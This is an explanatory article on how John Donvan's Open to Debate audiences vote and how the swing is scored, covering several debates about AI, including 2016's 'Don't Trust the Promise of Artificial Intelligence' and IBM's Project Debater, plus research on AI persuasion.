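# How John Donvan's debates are scored, and how their audiences voted on AI

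## How does a debate moderated by John Donvan work, and who wins it?

John Donvan is an American journalist who has moderated Open to Debate, a nonprofit series of public debates, since 2008. In each debate, two sides argue over a motion, which is a single statement or a yes/no question. The audience votes on the motion before the arguments (the first vote) and again after them (the final vote), and the side that gains more support between the two votes wins. The series has debated artificial intelligence repeatedly since 2016, but few of those debates have published results for both votes, so only those few show how an audience's views on a question about AI changed in one evening.

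Donvan came to the job from ABC News. Open to Debate's *About Us* lists his time as White House correspondent and postings in Moscow, London, Jerusalem and Amman. The financier Robert Rosenkranz founded the series in 2006 as Intelligence Squared U.S., the name it kept until 2023. According to a history that Intelligence Squared U.S. published, he had seen a debate by the British company Intelligence Squared in London in autumn 2005 and bought the American rights the following January. In WNYC's *Featuring 'Open to Debate'*, a radio interview from May 2026, Donvan said that Rosenkranz started the series because he thought public discourse had become polarised and wanted people to hear that their opponents had good-faith reasons for their views. In *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement*, Palmer quotes Clea Conner, then the organisation's chief executive, on a narrower target, cable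 news channels that people can watch all day without hearing an opposing opinion.

Donvan has said more than once that changing minds is not the goal. The scoring rule, though, rewards nothing except a gain in votes.

### From the motion to the final vote

Donvan told Harris (2015) in *How Does a Debate Moderator Work?*, an interview for Slate, that a debate takes six to eight months to put together. Roughly every quarter, the producers cut a long list of ideas to about 20, research whether each one contains a real disagreement, and then start wording motions. They look for debaters who have already taken a public position. Once the first debater agrees, the producers ask that person to suggest a partner and name the opponent they would least like to face.

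The wording of a motion can cause problems. Donvan's example was "When it comes to politics, the Internet is closing our minds." The producers had wanted the motion without its first clause, but could not find people willing to debate so sweeping a claim. They added the clause, and the debaters then spent much of the evening on what it meant. That is dull to listen to, and it makes the vote harder to interpret, because people who read the motion differently are voting on different claims.

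Early debates had three speakers on each side, and KNPR's *Intelligence Squared Special* (2011) still describes that format. By 2015 the rule was two speakers on each side, and the evening lasted about an hour and 45 minutes and followed a fixed order.

Donvan presents the motion and the audience casts its first vote. The organisation withholds the result from the debaters and audience until the end, according to Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*. The debaters then give their opening statements, alternating between the sides, with no interruptions and no obligation to rebut. Furman Library News' *Intelligence Squared Debates* gives seven minutes for each statement, but openings have since become shorter. Speakers had four minutes in a debate held online in May 2020, and two and a half in an early 2025 debate, Council on Foreign Relations' *Was Trump Right to Increase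 Tariffs on Chinese Imports?*. With four debaters, total opening time has fallen from 28 minutes to ten.

The middle of the debate is a discussion in which the debaters address each other and take questions from Donvan and the audience. In 2015 he added a "volley round", in which the debaters spent two minutes on one point in 30-second turns, with a bell. Each debater then makes a two-minute closing statement, again without interruption, and the audience votes a second time. In 2016 the count took about two minutes. Donvan read out the first vote, then gave each side's first and second results and the difference between them, one side at a time. He called the first side's gain "the number to beat".

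### What the moderator does

Donvan told Harris that he spends about 25 hours preparing in the week before a debate. He reads the debaters' recent work and watches videos of them to learn their speaking rhythms, so he can tell when someone is about to stop talking. He and the executive producer also call each team, and he reminds the debaters that they may lose, urges them to show the audience that they want to win, and apologises in advance for interrupting.

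Donvan's job as moderator is mostly interrupting debaters. If one debater talks for five minutes, the other side should get five too, and once both have rebutted, they have spent 20 minutes on a single point. So he tries to limit each speaker to about a minute and a half at a time. He waits for a breath or the end of a sentence, but breaks in anyway if neither comes. He estimates that debaters stop immediately 95 percent of the time when he interrupts.

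Donvan described his other interventions in The Speak Good Podcast's *How to Win Your Next Debate* (2021). He cuts off personal attacks immediately, partly because the person attacked will want several minutes to answer. He asks debaters who dodge a strong point whether they are conceding it, and tells those who keep repeating a prepared phrase that the audience has already heard it. These habits limit how far a side can win the vote by filling time or changing the subject. They also give the moderator some influence over which arguments get an answer.

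Donvan also gives the audience instructions. In Open to Debate's transcript of the 2016 debate on trusting AI, he asks for actual questions that take under 30 seconds, and tells people not to debate with the debaters. They may applaud a point they like but should not boo or hiss, and the most hostile noise he will accept is a "sardonic chuckle".

One of Donvan's instructions doesn't match the ballot. He told The Speak Good Podcast that before live events he asks people to judge which side did the better job of persuading, almost regardless of whether it persuaded *them*. In 2016 he introduced the final vote as the moment to learn which side had "argued the best". But voters pressed one if they agreed with the motion, two if they disagreed and three if they were undecided. Someone who still trusted AI but thought the sceptics had debated better that night had no obviously correct key to press.

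### The scoring rule

The rule compares changes, not totals. Write F₁ and F₂ for the share of the audience that votes for the motion in the first and the final vote, and A₁ and A₂ for the share that votes against it. Each side's swing is its final share minus its first share, in percentage points. The side for the motion wins if

F₂ − F₁ > A₂ − A₁

and the side against wins if the inequality runs the other way. Undecided votes count for neither side, although they stay in the total from which the shares are calculated. Equal swings make a tie. That had happened once in more than 100 debates by March 2016, on the motion "Smart Technology Is Making Us Dumb", and Donvan had to announce it from the lectern because the software had no screen for a tie.

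Rearranging the same inequality gives F₂ − A₂ > F₁ − A₁, so a side wins when its lead over the other side grows or its deficit shrinks. A side can therefore win while most of the audience still disagrees with it. For example, an audience might begin 20 percent in favour, 60 percent against and 20 percent undecided, and end 35 percent in favour, 62 percent against and 3 percent undecided. The side in favour would win because it gained 15 percentage points and its opponents gained 2.

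Donvan was explicit in 2016 that the difference counts "in percentage point terms". The organisation's format guide, however, awards victory to the side with the "greater percentage change" between the votes, and Furman Library News repeats the phrase. Taken literally, a percentage change is something else, namely the gain divided by the share the side started with. The two readings can produce different winners, as in this invented debate:

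| | First vote | Final vote | Change in percentage points | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 20% | 30% | +10 | +50% |
| Against | 50% | 65% | +15 | +30% |
| Undecided | 30% | 5% | −25 | −83% |

The side against the motion wins by 15 to 10 if the gains are measured in percentage points, but the side for it wins by 50 to 30 if they are measured as percentage change, because the same number of new supporters is a larger proportion of a smaller starting group. Applying a percentage rule literally would therefore always favor the side that began with less support.

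There is strong evidence that the organisation uses percentage points, and "percentage change" looks like loose wording rather than a second rule. The format guide gives the example of a debate on globalisation in which the side against the motion rose from 45 to 61 percent, and calls this a change of 16 percent. The difference is 16 points, whereas the percentage change would be about 36 percent. An article that Open to Debate published after a presidential debate in September 2016 is similarly loose, stating the rule in percentage points but writing the gains with a percent sign. *Winning a Debate*, an outside analysis, also scores the debates in points.

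The confusion also matters less often than it might seem. If one side gains support and the other loses support, the side that gained wins under both readings. The readings can produce different winners only when both sides move in the same direction, usually because both have gained people who were undecided at the start.

A vote's effect on the score also depends on where the voter started. A person who moves from undecided to one side improves that side's position by one vote. A person who switches from the opposing side improves it by two, because the other side also loses a vote. A person who agreed with the motion all along adds nothing. Harris had noticed this, and told Donvan that she and her friends pressed "undecided" at the start, whatever they thought, so that their later votes would count. Donvan asked what they had achieved beyond "skewing the reality". He assumed that some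 people did this, though probably too few to spoil the result, and conceded that a voter who starts out undecided has more power.

### From keypads to online votes, and a period without any

For the live debates, the organisation wired a small keypad to every seat in the hall. Voters held down key 1, 2 or 3 until the number appeared in the keypad's window, and the producers closed the vote after 15 or 20 seconds. A big advantage of this method is that both votes come from people who were in the room for the arguments.

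People outside the hall could also vote. Shore Fire Media's *NPR Series Intelligence Squared U.S. Releases New App* (2014) announced an app for Apple and Android phones that let people vote on upcoming debates and during live ones. According to its format guide, the organisation tracks the live and online audiences separately. Online votes could be rather informal. In September 2016 Open to Debate invited readers to vote twice on a presidential debate that was already over, once for whom they had expected to win and once for whether they had been right. The first vote therefore relied on readers' memory of what they had expected, when they already knew how the debate had gone.

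When the pandemic emptied the halls, voting at first continued online. In May 2020, during the organisation's second digital debate, on the Electoral College, Donvan directed viewers to vote through a link in the chat or at a web address, once before the arguments and once after (Open to Debate transcript). In autumn 2021, the organisation left the vote on "We Should Expand the Supreme Court" open for seven days, according to Open to Debate's *RESULTS*. The debate was released to the public on 1 October (Shore Fire Media, *Should We Expand the Supreme Court?*, 2021), and Open to Debate (2021) posted the result on the 8th. Supporters of one side could share the link during that week, which they could not do when the audience voted by keypad in a hall.

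At some point after that, the debates stopped including the vote. Donvan moderated the early 2025 tariff debate at the Council on Foreign Relations before a live audience, but the transcript goes straight from the introductions to the opening statements, with no first vote.

The format also loosened in other ways in the same years. Many debates are now one-on-one, and many motions are questions, so the sides argue "yes" and "no" instead of "for" and "against". Open to Debate's 2024 archive has several such motions, including "Is Religion a Force for Good?" More recently, the organisation matched the writer Curtis Yarvin with the economist E. Glen Weyl on whether a "CEO dictator" should rule the United States, and Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, with the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes on whether AI will make work obsolete. The swing is still calculated the same way, provided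 that somebody takes both votes.

Donvan explained the gap on WNYC in May 2026. He said the organisation had been holding debates without live audiences because of the pandemic, and tried leaving out the vote. He mentioned arguments for doing so but did not give them. The producers missed the energy, and the friction between debaters who are competing for something. They also missed the data, which he said had shown that up to a third of an audience would change its mind, and so that people were listening. The organisation has since brought back the vote. Open to Debate's *New This Week* describes a "live, voting audience" at a debate that month on government stakes in private companies.

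Donvan did not say when voting ended or when it returned. Both changes happened between the Supreme Court result of October 2021 and the interview of May 2026. Several of the AI debates he listed on WNYC took place in the last year of that period.

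## How did the audience move in the 2016 debate on trusting AI?

On 9 March 2016 Donvan moderated a debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence" at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York. Support for the motion rose from 30 percent of the audience before the debate to 59 percent after it. The full transcript shows that the side arguing for distrust repeatedly insisted it had nothing against AI.

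### A change of motion

The organisers had first announced a different debate. *Intelligence Squared U.S. Hosts Artificial Intelligence Debate with Lanier, Rothblatt, and more* (2016), a press release of 1 February on RoboticsTomorrow, gives the motion as "Artificial Intelligence: The Risks Could Outweigh the Rewards". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research and a pioneer of virtual reality, was to argue for it with James Barrat, a filmmaker and author of *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*.

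Shore Fire Media (2016), the series' publicist, has another version of the release under the same title. It lists Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur who wrote *The Internet Is Not the Answer*, in place of Barrat, and gives the old motion in one place and the new one in another. Neither version gives a reason. The debate no longer included the speaker most likely to argue that advanced AI could end humanity.

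The opposing side stayed the same. James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Martine Rothblatt ran the biotechnology company United Therapeutics and had commissioned a robot modelled on her wife. Both are transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans.

### Lanier and Keen against the promise

Lanier opened by separating the science and engineering of AI from the story that people tell about it, "perhaps the religion of it". In Open to Debate's transcript he says that he makes AI algorithms himself and cannot imagine a serious person opposing the research. He objected to the story, arguing that engineers cannot define "intelligent" or "conscious", so they cannot measure whether a machine has become either. He described a drinks machine he had seen, with fancy software for choosing its user's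 beverage. People found the machine hard to use, and calling its software intelligent didn't make it easier.

The story also deprived people of paid work. Lanier's lab worked on real-time translation for Skype, and he said it worked only by scraping examples from millions of translators without their knowledge. The software needed new examples every day to keep up with current events. If the public believes that a machine translates by itself, the translators look obsolete and nobody pays them, although the software would fail without them. Lanier wanted them to be paid. He opposed a basic income because it would treat people as unneeded when they were still needed, and because he expected the agency handing out the money to attract corruption.

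Keen worried more about what would happen if the technology worked. Google, Facebook and Amazon were spending billions on AI, and he thought they cared about profit and monopoly. He expected machines to drive, teach and practise medicine, and he feared most for the expert professions, which he called the backbone of the economy. This is hard to reconcile with Lanier's view that people are still needed. Keen also changed his position on digital minds. He called the idea of replicating a human mind "not outrageous" in his opening statement and a dangerous fantasy in his closing statement.

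### Hughes and Rothblatt for it

Hughes answered that AI is human intelligence in condensed form, like laws, universities and banking systems before it. He argued that distrusting its promise therefore meant distrusting the Enlightenment idea that people can improve the world by understanding it. He listed good uses in medicine and ecology and then, unprompted, bad ones, such as killing efficiently and suppressing dissent. He argued that the choice between them is political. He said AI could make leisure possible for everyone, but "it will not tax the rich". He added that pessimism in democracies would not stop China or North Korea from using it.

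Rothblatt made the largest claim of the evening, that AI would replicate the human mind. She said engineers would not have to copy the brain's connections, just as an aeroplane flies without copying a bird. The use that most amazed her was a "mental wheelchair" for people with dementia, which would recognise a patient's relatives and respond as the patient would have. She expected conscious machines to develop about as fast as satellite navigation, which had gone from nothing to three billion phones in 30 years. She thought they would be mostly friendly because people would choose which ones survived, much as buyers reject stoves that explode.

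Rothblatt and Hughes disagreed about work. Rothblatt said that tractors had replaced farm workers and people had found more interesting things to do. Hughes expected machines to do every job eventually, and welcomed that. Keen told them to make up their minds. Hughes replied that he wanted to abolish wage slavery, and that people would still have occupations, as aristocrats once did. Rothblatt soon endorsed a guaranteed income too.

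She was the only speaker who denied that AI might cause mass unemployment. The audience had heard about this danger before the first vote, when Robert Rosenkranz, the series' founder, described six computer scientists he had funded to beat the stock market. They had outperformed investment teams of hundreds, which he took as a sign that AI could replace highly educated workers. So the first vote did not quite measure opinion before any argument.

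### Little about machines escaping control

Mostly, people other than the debaters raised the possibility of catastrophe. A man in the audience asked how humans could stay safe once a computer was smarter than they were. Rothblatt rejected the division between human and artificial minds. Lanier compared such machines to markets, which already do things that planners cannot but which people can still treat as tools. Near the end, Donvan pointed out to Keen that his side had not used the scenario of machines taking over, and quoted Elon Musk as saying that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

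Keen mentioned Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book he thought had influenced Musk, but declined to use Bostrom's argument. He said an AI takeover was not impossible, but called it "an unhealthy part of the debate" because it was so speculative. Lanier said that a machine that kills people because it is clever and one that kills them because it is broken are both just badly engineered. Hughes, who was arguing against distrust, was the one who proposed precautions. He thought the risk was remote, but suggested resilient computer systems and a way to turn off parts of the internet.

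According to *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, Scientific American's report the next day, all four debaters agreed that films about murderous machines do the field a disservice. The 59 percent who ended up supporting the motion heard nobody argue at any length that AI could escape human control, so their votes don't show how persuasive that argument is.

### The live vote

Donvan announced every figure below except the final undecided share, the change in that share and the last row. Matsakis (2016), in the VICE article *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics*, gives the final undecided share as 11 percent, which matches the other two final shares, since they add up to 89 percent.

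| | First vote | Final vote | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the motion (don't trust) | 30% | 59% | +29 |
| Against the motion (trust) | 41% | 30% | −11 |
| Undecided | 29% | 11% | −18 |
| For, as a share of decided votes | 42% | 66% | +24 |

Lanier and Keen won easily, since their side gained support and the other side lost it. The last row leaves out undecided voters, following the method in Drutman's *How to win at Intelligence Squared US* (2016). At first, 30 of every 71 decided votes were for the motion, or 42 percent. At the end, 59 of every 89 were, or 66 percent. This 24-point rise is more than double the average shift Drutman found across the series.

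If the same people voted both times, at least 29 percent of the audience changed their vote, because the winning side grew by that much. The totals do not show where those people came from. The winning side may have gained 11 percent of the audience directly from the trust side and another 18 percent from the undecided. The same totals would result if every undecided voter had joined Lanier and Keen and 11 percent of the audience had moved from trust to undecided, without anyone switching directly from trust to distrust. According to *Winning a Debate*, the organisation recorded individual switches in debates from 2012 onwards, but that analysis does not list the figures for this one.

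At least one person did switch sides. Matsakis, who had written about the promise of future technology, felt informed enough to vote against the motion at first, but changed her vote at the end. She explained that she was no longer convinced AI would "save the world in any meaningful way". That is a narrower position than distrusting AI. She described her first vote as one for the future of AI, and a person could consistently support that future while doubting that AI will save the world.

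Keen had asked people to vote this way in his closing statement, telling them that they were debating only AI's promise, which he equated with the other team's ideology, and not AI itself or its potential. Lanier's distinction also impressed another journalist in the audience, Baer (2016), who wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Just Technology* that the debate had made him see AI in a whole new way. Some of the swing probably came from people who thought no worse of AI than before but now read the motion as a question about hype. Nobody asked voters which reading they had used, so the size of this effect is unknown.

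### Did people press the right key?

An attendee writing for IEET, the institute that Hughes ran, gave a less flattering explanation. The writer thought that Hughes and Rothblatt had the better arguments, was surprised by the result, and blamed the motion's wording. To express trust in AI, a voter had to vote against "Don't Trust", and the writer remembered this double negative confusing people in the hall. Some people who distrusted AI may have voted against the motion by mistake at first, then corrected their vote at the end. The writer also suspected that some voters had deliberately cast a misleading first vote to help their side.

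Before the first vote, Donvan told the audience to be careful because the motion had a negative in it. His explanation may not have helped much, since he told people who disagreed to press two for "don't Don't or Trust". Before the final vote he warned them again, and this time he matched each key to a team on the stage. These instructions were clearer, so the attendee's theory is plausible.

Confusion over the keys could account for the win, though, only if more than 20 percent of the audience had pressed the wrong key in the first vote and the right one in the second. That is about half of everyone who first voted to trust AI. The winning side gained 29 points and the other lost 11, a difference of 40. Each person who made this mistake adds two votes to that difference, one to the winning side's gain and one to the other side's loss.

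A smaller number of mistakes could still have exaggerated the swing. If 5 percent of the audience had made this error, the true first vote would have been 35 percent for and 36 percent against, and support among decided voters would have risen by 17 points instead of 24. Deliberate misvoting would distort the result only if one side's supporters did it more than the other's, and the IEET article gives no evidence of that.

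### The online vote

Unlike the audience in the hall, most online voters opposed the motion. VICE reported 57 votes for it and 87 against, or 40 percent to 60. These figures come from a single vote, so they can't show whether the debate changed the minds of people watching at home.

The article appeared the day after the debate, so people presumably cast these votes that night or the next day. It does not say whether they voted before or after hearing the arguments. In the autumn of 2016, Open to Debate's *The Votes Are In* described letting online viewers vote twice as "new this season", which suggests that they could vote only once in March. There is no online swing to compare with the live one.

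The online result closely resembles the live audience's first vote, in which 42 percent of decided voters were for the motion. Many online viewers may have voted before watching, or without watching at all, or they may have watched the whole debate and remained unconvinced. There is no way to tell from only 144 votes, cast by people who chose to take part.

### The arguments in 2026

Several of the evening's remarks about what AI could do are now out of date. Lanier told the audience that the technology was "still pretty crappy" on the inside and "not that impressive". Rothblatt, defending AI, said that Google did not have the intelligence of one nine-year-old girl. Hughes thought creative jobs were the safest and cited his daughter's work as an opera singer. AI now writes prose, composes music and makes pictures, though opera singers' jobs are safer than illustrators'. Lanier also pointed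 out that the program then playing the Go champion Lee Sedol had learned from human games, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any and beat the version that had defeated Lee.

His argument about language has lasted much better, because language models still learn from text that people wrote. He describes AI as "a collaboration of humans" in Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), and objects to erasing the contributors, much as he did in 2016. He still wants them to be paid. He told TechCentral.ie, with some amusement, that chatbots now write fluent defences of paying contributors because they have read so much about the idea. Their fluency counts against his old view that the machines were unimpressive, but it supports his point that their abilities come from people's writing.

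The argument over jobs has barely changed. On his podcast, Keen On America, Keen predicts that tens of millions of people will lose their jobs to AI over the next couple of decades, and in another episode he still asks who will own the machines. His co-host Keith Teare says in Keen On America's *Let Them Eat Intelligence* that intelligence is entirely human and AI is a tool for distributing it, which is close to what Hughes argued. Some investors share Rothblatt's optimism about work. Fortune (2026) reported that David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". Rothblatt also allowed 30 years for conscious machines, a period that ends in about 2046.

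## How did audiences vote in the later AI debates?

On 11 February 2019 Donvan moderated a debate between Harish Natarajan and Project Debater, an IBM system that builds arguments from a large store of articles and speaks them aloud. Natarajan held the record for the most victories in debating competitions. The motion was "We should subsidize preschools", so the vote tested an AI as a debater rather than an argument about AI.

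### Project Debater against Harish Natarajan

IBM staged the event at its own conference in San Francisco. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* puts the live audience at about 800, and *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion* (Carville and Kahn, 2019) describes it as journalists, industry insiders and software engineers. Both sides learned the motion 15 minutes in advance. Each then had four minutes for a speech, four for a rebuttal and two for a summary.

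Project Debater argued that preschool helps poor children, produces better students and reduces crime, and that helping the less fortunate is a moral obligation. Natarajan replied that the money would do more good elsewhere, and that such subsidies often become a political giveaway to the middle class. MPR News' *An Intelligence Squared debate* also quotes him as saying that the market would still price some people out.

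The series' usual rule applied, according to BusinessWorld's *AI takes on debate champion in first public debate*. Synced (2019) reported that opposition to the subsidies rose from 13 to 30 percent. Support for them, the machine's side, is usually reported to have fallen from 79 to 62 percent. Natarajan therefore won easily, although about twice as many people still supported the subsidies as opposed them.

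Natarajan's side gained 17 percentage points and the machine's side lost 17, but journalists disagreed about how close the result was. BusinessWorld called Natarajan's victory conclusive, and Fortune (2019) called it narrow. VentureBeat (2019) misread the result as a draw because it took the figures to mean that 17 percent of the audience on each side had changed their minds.

The audience also voted on which debater had better enriched their knowledge. Almost 60 percent chose Project Debater and 20 percent chose Natarajan, so people said they had learned more from the side they were moving away from. One explanation is that Natarajan's delivery was more persuasive. A week earlier, Natarajan had predicted that a human would still find it easier to convince a human audience. But Project Debater was also defending a view that most of the audience already held, which left few people to win over,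 and an audience at an IBM conference may have rated IBM's machine generously on the knowledge question.

That November IBM used Project Debater in a different role, to assist two human teams at the Cambridge Union as they debated whether AI would do more harm than good. Donvan did not moderate this debate.

### What language models can do in a debate now

IBM built Project Debater before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, so its defeat is a poor guide to current AI. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The debates were in the Oxford style, the format Donvan uses, and each had six turns. Five independent raters read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, picked a winner and scored 11 qualities from 0 to 100.

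The model was evenly matched with the humans, winning 51.2 percent of the time, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. A win rate over 100 debates would be a whole percentage, so 51.2 percent is presumably its share of the raters' 500 separate verdicts, or 256 of them. The model generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

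The raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they judged the winner, whether a human or the model had argued it. If people usually agree with the side they think argued better, the mismatch between Donvan's instructions and the ballot does less damage to the result. The finding doesn't show whether people adopt the better debater's view or decide that whoever agrees with them debated better.

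Newer models have persuaded people more than expert debaters did, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a typed chat with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

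Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They drew level only when the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

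Donvan's format sets a similar limit by giving both sides equal time. A current model might therefore match a champion on his stage but not beat one as clearly as it does in a chat window. This is a guess based on typed conversations, and it may not hold on stage, where a debater's voice and a live opponent also matter.

### Will AI make work obsolete?

On 25 February 2026 Donvan moderated a debate on that question at the Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg Center in Washington. Andrew Yang argued yes alongside Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT. Chris Hughes argued no alongside Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence and used to be the US science envoy for AI.

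Open to Debate's *The Hopkins Forum* (2026) outlines the general case for each side. AI already writes code, diagnoses diseases and designs buildings, and those who answer yes fear it will become efficient enough to put nearly every job at risk. The outline cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about a quarter of the global labour market could be lost to AI. Those who answer no expect AI to add to what workers can do. They accept that some jobs will suffer, but point out that people's drive to work survived the industrial and information revolutions. The four debaters also discussed education, self-driving cars and the unemployment rate, according to Open to Debate's *Debate on Artificial Intelligence and Workforce With Chris Hughes and Andrew Yang*.

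The answer depends a lot on what "obsolete" means. Someone who believed the Goldman Sachs figure and was alarmed by it could still vote no, because three quarters of the labour market would remain.

The final vote was 62 percent "no" and 21 percent "yes", according to Open to Debate's *Politico “Playbook PM”*. No first vote is available, so nobody can calculate the swing or say who won under Donvan's rule. For instance, if the audience had started at 55 percent "no" and 10 percent "yes", Yang and Johnson would have won by gaining 11 points to their opponents' 7, even though the final vote was about three to one against them. The poll shows that at least the final vote had returned by February 2026.

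### Automation and democracy

Much more complete figures are available for a debate on the motion "Automation Will Crash Democracy", held at Hunter College in New York on 14 May 2018. Ian Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and the political scientist Yascha Mounk argued for the motion. Alina Polyakova of the Brookings Institution and Andrew Keen argued against it. Two years earlier, Keen had urged an audience not to trust AI's promise.

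Mounk had the most carefully built argument. In the transcript from Open to Debate (2018), he starts from a model in which democracy takes hold when elites would lose more by crushing it than by tolerating it. He argues that automation would concentrate income and increase demands for redistribution, making democracy more expensive for the rich. Robots could also replace the soldiers, guards and workers whose cooperation elites have needed since the French Revolution, which would make democracy easier to crush. Mounk was assuming machines with general intelligence. After the closing statements he said he didn't know whether those would arrive, and that without them automation would be "quite a lot more manageable".

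Bremmer worried about information as well as jobs. He said the internet had once helped people discover that their governments were corrupt, but that companies and governments now used it to learn about people. He answered the claim that industrial revolutions always create work by saying that they had not done so for horses.

Keen objected to the word "will" in the motion. He argued that it made the crash inevitable and left out people's ability to repair what technology breaks, as they had after industrialisation. Polyakova, who grew up in the Soviet Union, argued that technology threatens authoritarian governments more than democracies. Her example was Telegram, a messaging service that Russians had used to organise protests and that the Kremlin was trying to shut down.

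Donvan announced that support for the motion had risen from 25 to 45 percent, while opposition had fallen from 49 to 47 percent. Bremmer and Mounk, who argued for the motion, won even though slightly more people still opposed it than supported it.

Open to Debate also published a second tally with slightly different totals, in which support for the motion rose from 28 to 43 percent and opposition from 47 to 48 percent. It tracks individual voters, so it may cover only people who voted both times. Open to Debate did not specify in the tally whether they were the live or the online audience. The table gives each group as a percentage of all voters in the tally. The small numbers who moved to undecided are placed where they best fit the totals.

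| First vote | Ended for | Ended against | Ended undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| Against | 14% | 30% | 3% |
| Undecided | 11% | 9% | 5% |

In this tally, 47 percent of voters changed their vote, including 22 percent who switched sides. The totals alone show a gain of 15 points for one side and 1 point for the other, so about three times as many voters changed their vote as the totals suggest. The 47 percent is also well above the 32 percent that Open to Debate's *Andrew Yang and Chris Hughes Debate* gives for a typical debate.

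### Debates with no vote available

Most of Donvan's other AI debates have no voting figures. Several took place in the years when the organisation was leaving out the vote, which probably explains the gap.

In September 2022 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution discussed whether AI would do more harm than good. Acemoglu argued that AI was then mainly good for advertising, surveillance and automation, and that all three deepened inequality (Open to Debate, 2022). West blamed tax and social policy more than the technology, and expected regulation to catch up, as it had with cars. Acemoglu agreed with much of this but thought adjustment was slow and unreliable. He said that early industrial machinery in Britain lowered textile workers' wages and lengthened their days, and that improvement took more than a century. A vote would have been hard to interpret,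 because both men thought AI was doing harm and both wanted policy to change. Acemoglu also suggested that human-level AI might be 200 years away, which now looks far too long.

Open to Debate (2023) asked the same question about ChatGPT that February. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized ChatGPT, and Keith Teare, Keen's podcast co-host, defended it.

Donvan moderated "Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?" before a live audience in Baltimore. WNYC's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* dates the debate to 14 May 2025. Open to Debate's *Newsletter* summarises the arguments but reports no vote. Lindsay Gorman, a technology policy expert, and the former congressman Will Hurd argued that it could. Gorman said the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek had named chip bans as a key barrier, and Hurd thought the first country to reach artificial general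 intelligence would gain an enormous advantage. Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, and the former diplomat Susan Thornton argued that it could not. Thornton said the controls cost American companies a third of their market, and Triolo said they had prevented the two countries from working together on AI safety.

In September 2025 Donvan moderated a debate at the Council on Foreign Relations about whether humans or AI should make decisions to kill in war. Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* lists two speakers for each answer. Metacast's *Wartime Kill Decisions* (2026) shows that Open to Debate reissued the recording in April 2026 because of the war with Iran, so the two episodes are the same debate. A week later, Open to Debate released *Will the AI Bubble Burst?* (2026), a debate between Ryan Cummings of Stanford, who argued yes, and the venture capitalist Magnus Grimeland.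 Open to Debate's *Do The Dangers Of Artificial Intelligence Outweigh Its Blessings?* lists an older debate, "All Hail the Driverless Car!", also without a vote.

### Two debates that Donvan did not moderate

The Canadian series Munk Debates held a similar vote on 22 June 2023, on the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. This audience heard a full argument that people could lose control of AI, which Donvan's audience in 2016 had not.

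About 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution at first. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing against it, which left support at about 64 percent and gave LeCun and Mitchell the win. The summary in Munk Debates' *The Hub* (2023) says that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but 3 points is the net change, and many more people could have switched in opposite directions.

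Even the 3-point change is doubtful, because the voting system failed at the end of the evening and people had to vote by email. If one in eight of the resolution's supporters had not done so, while every opponent had, support would have dropped from 67 to 64 percent without anyone changing their mind.

According to AllSides' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* (2025), The Free Press, an American news outlet, held a debate in San Francisco in May 2025 on whether the truth would survive AI. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, and Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, said it would. The author Nicholas Carr and Jaron Lanier, who had won with Keen in 2016, said it would not. Li compared AI to fire, cars and printed books, which all do damage that people have learned to manage. Lanier said the problem was the concentration of wealth and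 power around AI's owners.

The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco* reports that 68 percent of the 900 people there began as optimists. Lanier and Carr persuaded 23 percent of the audience to switch to their side, more than their opponents did, and won. The Free Press does not give the final shares, and they can't be calculated by subtracting 23 from 68 because some people may have moved the other way.

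### Did the side that began ahead lose ground?

The table gives the live results where there are any. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Debate | First vote | Final vote | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderated by Donvan** | | | |
| Don't Trust the Promise of AI (2016) | For 30%, against 41% | For 59%, against 30% | For +29, against −11 |
| Automation Will Crash Democracy (2018) | For 25%, against 49% | For 45%, against 47% | For +20, against −2 |
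| All Hail the Driverless Car! (late 2010s) | – | – | – |
| We Should Subsidize Preschools, with an AI debater (2019) | For 79%, against 13% | For 62%, against 30% | For −17, against +17 |
| Will AI Do More Harm Than Good? (2022) | – | – | – |
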